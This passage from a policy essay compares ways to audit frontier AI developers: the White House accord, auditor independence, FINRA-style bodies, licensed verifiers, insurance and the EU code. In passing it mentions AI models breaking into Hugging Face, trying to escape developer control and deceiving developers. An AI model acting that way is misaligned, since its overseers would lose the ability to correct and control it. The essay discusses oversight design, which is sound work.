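| Aim to have the board's independent committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor probably matters most to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already named outside evaluators. Stan points out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore sign a contract on 31 December and wait a year for the first report.

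The companies will also hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit. An auditor hired that early could help write better standards, but would then be judging its own work. The standards are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum, which would make their audit results hard to compare.

Even the board meeting is only a goal, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. The deadlines still improve on the accord, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor.

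### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord requires an independent assessment but does not specify who may carry it out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI, calls this a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

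She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests a developer's controls and reports that they work. If the firm helped design those controls, it has a reason to approve of them. If the biggest risks were outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. A developer that dislikes a finding may also push to narrow the scope after the work has begun.

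Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, follow defined criteria, explain their methods, state in their reports what they left out, and let another body review the quality of their work. She also suggests accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that an assessor is competent and impartial.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as a note on the article discloses, so Desai's company would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor openly makes the commercial argument that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. But Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire auditors, said when it announced its work with Accenture that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how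 they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them. Because a buyer of audits also says that standards are missing, the sellers' interest is a weak reason to doubt it.

Their interest matters more when they propose a solution. METR's staff found problems in Anthropic's risk reports because they understand how AI research works. A strict accreditation rule written by established audit firms might exclude METR and admit a firm with tidy procedures but little knowledge of advanced models. Desai herself says that technical evaluators and professional auditors bring different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

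The auditing profession does have some useful practices. Desai describes a joint product from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI systems. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests would miss an update like the one OpenAI released and withdrew within four days, but they would catch slower changes that a yearly audit would miss.

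A useful definition of independence could simply bar an auditor from owning shares in the developer, assessing controls the auditor designed, or earning more than a set share of its income from one client. The 2003 Wall Street settlement went further, because its monitors could not take other work from a firm for three years after examining it. The White House could ask the six companies to accept such terms without waiting for Congress.

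### The case for voluntary promises

At the signing, Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised developers' "tremendous self-policing" so far. Trump also doubted that outsiders could police the models, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

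The best argument for the accord is that six competing companies accepted the same four commitments in one day, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had made the House's earlier ideas for legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A detailed law could also lock in one testing method just as newer models made it inadequate. Mark Zuckerberg said the commitments were "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and the accord's text leaves room for later legislation.

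A shared promise may also make it easier for developers to be cautious. A developer that spends months on safety while its rivals release new models can lose customers, but it loses fewer if the rivals have to do the same work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the developers were "moving together as one" and that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". The second claim is too strong. Companies would not need to promise one another safety if it never slowed them down, and OpenAI itself said that its security work in the summer of 2026 had brought great cost and delays.

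The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also welcomed the approach with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its analyst Londono (2026) calls the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Duball, company emails showed executives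 calling for faster testing. The accord's internal teams could face the same pressure.

The government announced no way to enforce the commitments, but existing law may provide one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against a company that deceives the public, including one that breaks a public promise. Vague promises are harder to enforce, though. If Meta announces in December that it will test every major model for a certain risk before release, the FTC could later establish whether it did. It would have far more trouble proving that Meta's controls were not "robust". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and left out the FTC.

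### How FINRA regulates brokers

Many developers and politicians who want something firmer point to FINRA, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for American brokers. It is a private non-profit that writes rules for its members, inspects them, investigates complaints, and can fine or expel them.

It differs from the British press regulators in four main ways:

- Membership. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join. A broker who dislikes a ruling can't leave and stay in business, as the Express and Star newspapers could when they left the Press Complaints Commission.
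- Funding. Members pay compulsory fees, based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, which Leveson would have restricted, although its policy is to ignore fines when it sets staff pay.
- The board. Members of the public hold more seats than the industry does. Small, medium and large firms elect some of the industry's members, so the biggest firms can't fill every seat.
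- The agency above it. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its punishments.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them with little financial risk. It can also demand a member's records and punish a refusal. The Press Complaints Commission had to take the News of the World at its word, but an investigator with FINRA's powers could have demanded records of the paper's payments to private investigators.

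The SEC was less closely involved at first, according to a Cato Institute essay on AI regulation. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act later extended the system to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation left too many gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over many more of the private bodies' rules and punishments.

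FINRA's record is mixed. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been a vice-chairman of FINRA's predecessor, and its inspectors examined his brokerage for years without discovering the fraud. Favoritism toward an industry insider may not explain that failure, since the SEC also missed the fraud after an outside analyst had sent it detailed warnings. Having a government agency oversee a private regulator adds a second chance to catch a problem, but both can fail.

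### A FINRA for AI

Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, are among those who have proposed an AI version. The Cato Institute describes how one might work. Technical experts would write and update the tests, and accredited evaluators would examine the most capable models before and after release. The private body could investigate weak safeguards, order repairs or recommend revoking a model's certificate. A federal agency would review the most important standards and make the final decision on blocking a release.

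The design would solve several of the accord's problems. Developers could not choose the mildest examiner or leave after a harsh report, and they would all pay whether or not their models passed. The examiner could demand records a developer would rather withhold. The body could also hire people at salaries the civil service might not match.

The body's small membership would be a weakness. If the accord's six signatories paid equal shares, each would supply a sixth of its income, whereas an average FINRA member supplies about 1/3,000 of FINRA's. Compulsory fees would prevent any one company from withholding its money, but the six could jointly press for a smaller budget. The body would also hire many of its experts from the same companies, and some would hope to return. A board with a majority from outside the industry would help if its members understood the evidence well enough to disagree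 with the developers.

Large developers could also use the rules against new competitors. If the body required every new model to pass tests costing $20 million, OpenAI or Google could easily pay, but a start-up might give up. Desai is similarly concerned that expensive audits would shut out smaller firms, and wants the requirements to match the risk. A rule that applied only to models above a certain level of ability would protect most small companies, but somebody would have to choose the level.

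The constitution limits how much power Congress can give such a body. Courts have let private organisations help to regulate an industry as long as public officials supervise them and keep the final authority. In November 2024 a federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the merits. Opponents have raised similar objections to the private authority that Congress created to police horse racing.

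An AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would hold at least as much power over a developer as FINRA holds over a broker. If the government supervised the regulator loosely, a court might strike it down, but if the government reviewed every decision, the regulator would become as slow as the agency its founders wanted to avoid. Supporters can reduce this problem but not remove it, because the power to block a release is both the most useful for safety and the one that most needs public control.

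By early December 2026 Congress had not created an AI version of FINRA. Lawmakers had shown interest in the idea, but Trump still opposed federal AI legislation, according to Duball. Without a law, such a body could not make anyone join or pay, the same problem the Press Complaints Commission had.

### Several specialised bodies

The Cato Institute concludes that Congress should not copy FINRA directly. It prefers a group of small private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would decide which models the system covered and set the minimum tests.

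This plan divides the work by how coercive it is. Private bodies would do research, write tests and carry out audits. Some might also issue temporary certificates or recommend repairs. A federal agency could force a company to hand over evidence, fine it or stop a release. A private body could do so only if the agency promptly reviewed its decision. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews, decide whether a company could sell the model during an appeal, and name the court that would hear the appeal.

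Cato's plan addresses constitutional problems more carefully than conflicts of interest. Cato hopes that competition between evaluators would produce better tests, but S&P and Moody's appear to have become more generous with their ratings when Fitch took customers from them. Cato acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator and that evaluators might compete by weakening their standards. To guard against this, it relies on CAISI's minimum standards, evaluators auditing one another, and published measures of evaluators' performance. The audits between evaluators resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, which made auditors more honest for as long as the measurements were funded.

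It is also unclear who would examine a model that tried to escape its developer's control. Cybersecurity experts could examine the break-in at Hugging Face, and biologists could test whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, but no agency has long experience with models that deceive their developers. CAISI could take on that work, although Cato would give it only a small set of shared questions. A single model would still need approval from several bodies.

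### Licensed verifiers and their certificates

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to certify AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a similar idea in 2019. Under their proposal, the government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

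The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would use licensed IVOs, and Connecticut has chosen to pilot them. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, failed. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies for up to three years at a time and could have withdrawn approval from any that lost its independence from the industry. Developers would not have had to seek a certificate, but those with one could have used it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

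That defence gave developers a reason to join without forcing them to. It also made a certificate valuable even if the safety checks behind it were poor. High credit ratings had similar legal value for bond issuers, whether or not investors believed them.

A legal defence for certified developers might also have kept evidence hidden. The public learned about the 377 flagged messages in Adam Raine's conversations because his parents sued OpenAI. If a certificate had let OpenAI defeat the lawsuit early, the family could have lost the chance to see the company's logs. A narrower defence could protect certified developers from punitive damages while still letting victims sue for compensation and obtain records.

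The main objection to IVOs is that developers would pick and pay them. Unlike a credit rating agency, an IVO could lose its licence for being lenient. How much this would help depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an IVO can gain $5 million a year by going easy on its clients, and its licence is worth $50 million. Leniency would be profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is at least 10% a year. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports, but before the experiment nobody repeated their measurements, so the chance of losing a certificate was close to zero.

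A government could make the threat credible by retesting a random sample of the models each IVO certified. It could also assign the IVO and set the fee, as Gujarat now does for factory audits. Other states would learn more from Connecticut's pilot if it compared developers who chose their IVO with developers whose IVO officials had picked by lot. Connecticut may have too few developers for the comparison to give clear results, but even a few retests would show whether certificates were reliable.

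### Compulsory insurance

Another way to keep examiners honest is to make them pay for their mistakes. A compulsory insurance law would bar developers from releasing a model without cover for the harm it might cause. The insurer would inspect the model, set a premium and compensate anyone the model harmed. Unlike an auditor, who keeps the fee even after passing a dangerous model, an insurer that did so could lose many times the premium.

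Insurers have improved safety before. In the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sold insurance and inspected its customers' boilers. It had good records of accidents, boilers changed slowly, and an explosion in one factory didn't cause explosions in others.

AI differs in all three respects. Insurers have few past losses to base a price on, and a model may change before they have collected more. One flaw can also harm millions of users at once, so an insurer can't rely on most of its customers staying safe in any given year. It might charge so much that developers stop releasing useful models, or it might refuse to cover the largest risks.

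The limit on the policy is a deeper problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $20 million test would halve that chance. The test would save society $500 million a year on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $5 million, so it would have no financial reason to demand the test. The limit would have to be above $4 billion for the insurer to gain from it.

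American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by making operators share the cost of accidents. Each operator must buy private insurance, and after a very large accident all of them must pay into a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. This arrangement gives operators a reason to worry about one another's safety. A similar fund for AI would give Anthropic and Google a financial interest in whether Grok was safe, but it would not cover a disaster that cost hundreds of billions.

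Insurance also works only for harms that a court would make somebody pay for. A family may be able to prove that a chatbot's advice led to a death, but nobody can easily sue over millions of slightly worse decisions or a gradual loss of trust in the news. An insurer would rather settle a claim privately than publish evidence that might encourage other claims. And the developer would choose its own insurer, although it would have less to gain from a careless one, because an insurer that sold cover too cheaply would eventually run out of money.

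### Funding the parts separately

Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would instead fund three things separately: the standards for judging models, the infrastructure that evaluators need, and the evaluations themselves.

This matters because control of one part can undermine independence in the others. An evaluator with its own grant may still depend on a developer for computing power, and may judge that developer leniently to keep it. An organisation that wrote the standard and also charged for testing against it could profit from making the tests expensive or the standard easy to pass. Shared testing facilities would also help small evaluators, who can't afford to build a secure data centre for a six-week project.

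Separate funding would not give evaluators access to an unreleased model, however. The developer would still have to send the model to the shared facility or let the evaluators in. Separate funding also doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, so a company could still pick the most lenient one. The plan would therefore work better alongside a law on access than in place of one.

### Outside evaluation in the EU code

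The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing outside evaluation into its rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they are complying with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluation requirement, and Meta refused to sign.

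That chapter requires developers of the most capable models to have qualified, independent outsiders test those models for serious risks, in addition to the developers' own tests. To qualify under the code, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect the company's secrets.

A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but a company could offer such poor terms that nobody qualified would apply. It would then have to explain to the European Commission why no outsider took part, and the Commission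 could compare its terms with those other companies had offered.

The developer still chooses the evaluator and will often pay it. Unlike under the White House accord, a regulator can get involved when the result looks doubtful. The Commission can demand documents and appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. It can fine a developer that breaks the law up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta did not sign the code but still has to obey the act. The Commission's slow progress on Grok and on Meta's scam advertisements suggests that decisions under these powers may take years.

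### The plans compared

The table assesses six of the plans using the five questions from the start. It assumes that an AI version of FINRA would have the same powers as the original.

| Plan | Who picks the examiner? | Who pays? | Who can obtain the evidence? | Who controls publication? | Who can act on a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Left to the company | The examiner, if the developer agrees | Left to the company; reports go to its board committee | The developer |
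| One AI body like FINRA | The body | All members, through compulsory fees | The body | The body, within legal limits | The body, under a federal agency |
| Cato's specialised bodies | Not settled | Not settled | A federal agency can compel disclosure | Not settled for individual reports | A federal agency |
| Licensed IVOs | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The IVO, as a condition of its certificate | Depends on the licence | The IVO, by refusing a certificate |
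| Compulsory insurance | The developer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, as a condition of cover | Mostly the insurer and the developer | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can add its own experts | Usually the developer | The Commission | Reports go to the Commission; the public may see less | The Commission |

The plans are weakest on publishing what auditors find. An IVO or an insurer could learn that a model was dangerous and privately refuse to approve it, and the developer could then try a different one. Insurers and verifiers would need to report refusals to a shared register, so that the next one knew to look more closely. A regulator could keep the register confidential if the details would help an attacker.

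Plans that depend on a certificate or an insurance policy at release could also miss accidents during development, like the break-in at Hugging Face. The White House accord covers training, so in that respect the voluntary promise is broader than a law that applies only from the point of sale. For an IVO or an insurer to cover training too, a developer would need a certificate or a policy before it began a dangerous training run, when the examiner would have little to judge except the company's plans.
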